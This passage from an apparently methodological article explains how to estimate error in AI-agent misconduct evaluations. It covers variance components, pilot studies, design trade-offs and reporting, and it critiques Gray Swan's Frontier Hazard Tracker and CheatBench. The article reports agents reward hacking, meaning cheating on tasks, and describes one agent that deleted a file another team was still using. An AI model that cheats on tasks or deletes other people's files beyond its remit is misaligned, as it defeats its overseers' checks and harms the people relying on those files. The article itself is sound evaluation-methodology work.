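| Scenarios × wordings | 0.0100 | 0.00025 | 0.00008 |
| Runs | 0.0600 | 0.00150 | 0.00013 |
| Judges | 0.0020 | 0.00200 | 0.00067 |
| Scenarios × judges | 0.0060 | 0.00015 | 0.00005 |
| Judge repeats | 0.0100 | 0.00025 | 0.00001 |
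| Total | 0.1284 | 0.00555 | 0.00207 |

The smallest design has a standard error of √0.00555, or about 7.4 percentage points. Differences in the judges' leniency account for less than 2% of the variance of one grade but 36% of the variance of the average, because averaging over 40 scenarios doesn't reduce them. The variance in leniency is 0.002, a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points, so one judge's grades could easily give a misconduct rate of 11% and another's 19%.

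An evaluator who sees only the 40 grades would use the usual formula and calculate an error of √(0.15 × 0.85 / 40), or 5.6 points. This understates the error by a quarter because it leaves out the effects of the wording and the judge, which affect all 40 grades alike. Messing found that the formula understated the error by 53% to 70% in tests of safety and political ideology.

Repeating the whole test with the same wording and judge would make the scores look even more precise. Only the runs and the judge's repeat noise would change, so the scores would have a standard deviation of √(0.070/40), or 4.2 points. After ten repeats, the evaluator might report an average with a standard error of 1.3 points, when the true standard error would be 6.3 points.

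The next table compares four designs. The last column treats the judges as fixed, so the claim covers misconduct only as these judges rate it.

| Design | Runs | Grades | Standard error, judges random | Standard error, judges fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 scenarios, one wording, run and judge | 40 | 40 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| The same with three judges | 40 | 120 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| 120 scenarios, one wording, run and judge | 120 | 120 | 5.9 | 3.8 |
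| 40 scenarios, three wordings, four runs of each, three judges | 480 | 1,440 | 4.5 | 3.7 |

Treating the judges as fixed removes the judges term but keeps the scenarios × judges term, because the same judges could still score new scenarios in unexpected ways. The choice between fixed and random judges matters most for the design with 120 scenarios. If the judge is fixed, that design is nearly as precise as the last design and uses a quarter of the runs. Its error with a random judge would stay above √(0.0004 + 0.0020), or 4.9 points, however many scenarios were added.

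### A pilot to estimate the components

An evaluator needs a pilot to get numbers like these. The pilot could use 20 scenarios in three wordings, with two runs of each version, for a total of 120 runs. Each of six judges would grade every run once and 40 of the runs a second time, for a total of 960 grades. Messing recommends starting with a broad set of plausible judges, and adding judges usually takes little extra work because they can all grade the same saved runs.

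The evaluator can work backwards from the last step, as in EVA-Bench, to estimate the judge's repeat noise, the run noise and the scenarios term. The effects of wordings and judges need a further split because the evaluator uses every wording and every judge with every scenario. When the wording changes, the shift in scores common to all scenarios belongs to the wordings term. The remaining variation, after subtracting run and judge noise, belongs to the scenarios × wordings term. Comparing different judges' grades of the same runs separates the judges term from the scenarios × judges term in the same way.

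Software can estimate all of these at once. Messing used the R package lme4, with random terms for items, prompts and the interactions, but treated the judge model and temperature as fixed. An evaluator who wants the result to hold for new judges would add a random term for judges. For pass/fail grades, a model like NIST's may fit better, but its components are in log-odds, so an evaluator has to convert them before using the formula above.

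The pilot would estimate the variance between judges much more precisely than the variance between wordings. All six judges see the same runs, so run noise cancels when the evaluator compares them. Noise from other sources would add only about 0.0004 to the variance of the judges' averages, compared with a true judge variance of 0.002. Different wordings need different runs, so run noise does not cancel between them. Together with the scenario-by-wording interaction, it would add about 0.002 to the variance of the wordings' averages, five times the true wording variance of 0.0004. The pilot could therefore easily estimate the wording variance as zero, which would not show that wording has no effect on scores.

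A rough pilot can be enough to choose a design. In one of Messing's tests, a small pilot led to the same broad recommendations as a full study eight times its size. In simulations under the standard assumptions, the method identified the most useful next investment every time.

### What to buy first

The first improvement is to divide the scenarios among three wordings and three judges, instead of using one of each throughout, so that each judge grades each wording about equally often. With 40 scenarios and one run of each, this lowers the standard error from 7.4 to 6.3 points without any extra runs or grades. Having all three judges grade every run would lower it further only to 6.1.

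The next step should usually be to add new scenarios. With 120 scenarios, one run of each, and the same rotation, the standard error is 4.3 points. This is slightly lower than for the largest design in the table, which uses four times as many runs and 12 times as many grades. If only 40 scenarios exist, running each one three times, with a different wording and judge each time, gives a standard error of 5.0 points.

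Scenarios can be expensive to write and check, however. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per scenario is approximately

√((variance within a scenario / variance between scenarios) × (cost of a scenario / cost of a run))

If each run of a scenario uses a new wording and a new judge, the variance within a scenario is 0.010 + 0.060 + 0.006 + 0.010 = 0.086. The variance between scenarios is 0.040, so the ratio of within-scenario to between-scenario variance is 2.15. When a scenario costs as much as four runs, the formula gives √(2.15 × 4), or about three runs per scenario. When a scenario costs as much as one run, the formula gives between one and two.

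Messing compared ways of allocating calls on MMLU, where an answer key shows the true accuracy. The decision study's plan was to add new questions first, then new wordings once all 200 available questions had been used. Using two-thirds of the calls to repeat the same question in the same wording gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as following this plan. At the larger call budgets, the plan's error was also about half that of using every question once.

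The order of priorities changes for two kinds of claim. If the claim covers only these 40 scenarios, the scenario term drops out of the error, and repeated runs become the best way to reduce what remains. Going from one run to three, rotating the wording between runs, then lowers the error from 5.4 to 3.9 points. Reporting pass^k requires at least k runs of each scenario in the same wording, so running each wording once is not enough.

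Buying more grades does not correct a bias that all the judges share. An evaluator who has already bought a thousand grades would do better to pay people to label a sample of runs before buying a thousand more.

### What to report

A reader should be able to find the following in a reliability study:

1. the claim, the object it concerns (such as a model or a model in one scaffold), and whether it covers other scenarios, wordings and judges;
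2. the number of scenarios, wordings, runs and judges, and how the design combined them;
3. what the evaluator held fixed, including the tools, temperature, memory and time limits, and the judges' instructions;
4. how many runs the evaluator discarded or repeated, and why;
5. each variance component, with an interval;
6. the standard error, and which sources it includes;
7. pass^k beside the average, with the value of k;
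8. how well the judges agreed with people who had not seen their grades;
9. exact versions of the model, scaffold and judges, and the dates of the runs and the grading.

Applied to the largest design in the worked example, with the judge variance taken from the pilot, the list might produce this paragraph:

> Agent X (model 2.1 in scaffold 0.9) broke an explicit rule in 15% of runs. For new scenarios, wordings and judges of the same kind, the standard error is 4.5 points and the 95% interval is 6% to 24%. For these three judges alone, the standard error is 3.7 points. The agent attempted 40 scenarios in three wordings, four times each, from 2 to 6 November 2026. Three judges (versions in the appendix) graded all 480 runs on 9 November. Tools, temperature, time limits and judge instructions stayed the same. The evaluator repeated six runs that hit server errors. The variance components, with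 95% intervals, are scenarios 0.040 (0.023–0.073), wordings 0.0004 (0–0.041), scenarios × wordings 0.010 (0.003–0.021), runs 0.060 (0.052–0.070), judges 0.002 (0.0005–0.014), scenarios × judges 0.006 (0.004–0.009) and judge repeats 0.010 (0.008–0.012). The agent followed the rule in all four runs for 69% of scenario-wording pairs (pass^4). Two people labelled 100 runs without seeing the grades, and the judges' majority verdict matched their labels on 96.

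The pass^4 figure is well above 0.85⁴, or 52%, because the agent's misconduct is concentrated in certain scenarios. The interval for the wording component is very wide because the study used only three wordings. At the top of that interval, the standard error of the misconduct rate would be 12.5 points instead of 4.5, which a reader who saw only the 4.5 would not know. Rotating through ten wordings would take no more runs than rotating through three and would give a much more precise estimate of the component.

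### A published example: the Frontier Hazard Tracker

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of the tests is for reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. Each of 20 models has a score, which is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%.

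In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) adds that the scenarios come from 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using. Faisal also reports that the company repeated each variant five times. If every scenario had one variant, there would be 125 runs per model and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, which is not a multiple of 0.8%, so at least some scenarios must have had a number of runs other than five.

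Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points. The 3.3-point gap between Opus and GPT-6.2 Astra is then about two standard errors, and fewer if Astra's score also has error. A paired comparison on the same scenarios would be a better test, and Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, so comparing it with Opus doesn't require this care.

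The sources of variance included in the interval depend on how Gray Swan calculated it. Resampling the 25 scenarios would account for differences between scenarios and noise between runs, but not for variation in the leniency of whatever decides that a run counts as cheating. If that leniency had a standard deviation of 1 point, Opus's standard error would rise from 1.7 to about 2.0. Scenarios in the same environment may also be similar, in which case the 25 scenarios provide less information than 25 unrelated ones would.

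The small number of scenarios matters most for the models that cheat least. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says the cheating rate should be "very close to 0%" because agents meet such temptations many times a day. But 25 scenarios cannot establish a rate that low. An agent that cheated in none of them could still be prone to cheating in up to 11% of similar scenarios, since 0.89²⁵ is about 5%. Running the same 25 scenarios more times would not lower that limit.

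Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. This protects the scores from one kind of inflation, but it also prevents outsiders from trying the scenarios in other wordings. According to its press release (Gray Swan, 2026), the company pays for its public tests itself and has a conflict-of-interest policy.

The press release also shows why scores need dates and version numbers. It reports scores from 0.7% to 9.5% for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the lowest score in the later coverage is 0.8%. Either at least one score changed or the two sources calculated it differently.

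CheatBench, another test of cheating, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, gives quite different rates. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, and the next lowest was 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The 11% lies outside Gray Swan's interval for the same model. The two organisations chose different scenarios and may count different things as cheating, and an interval based on one set of 25 scenarios does not account for either.
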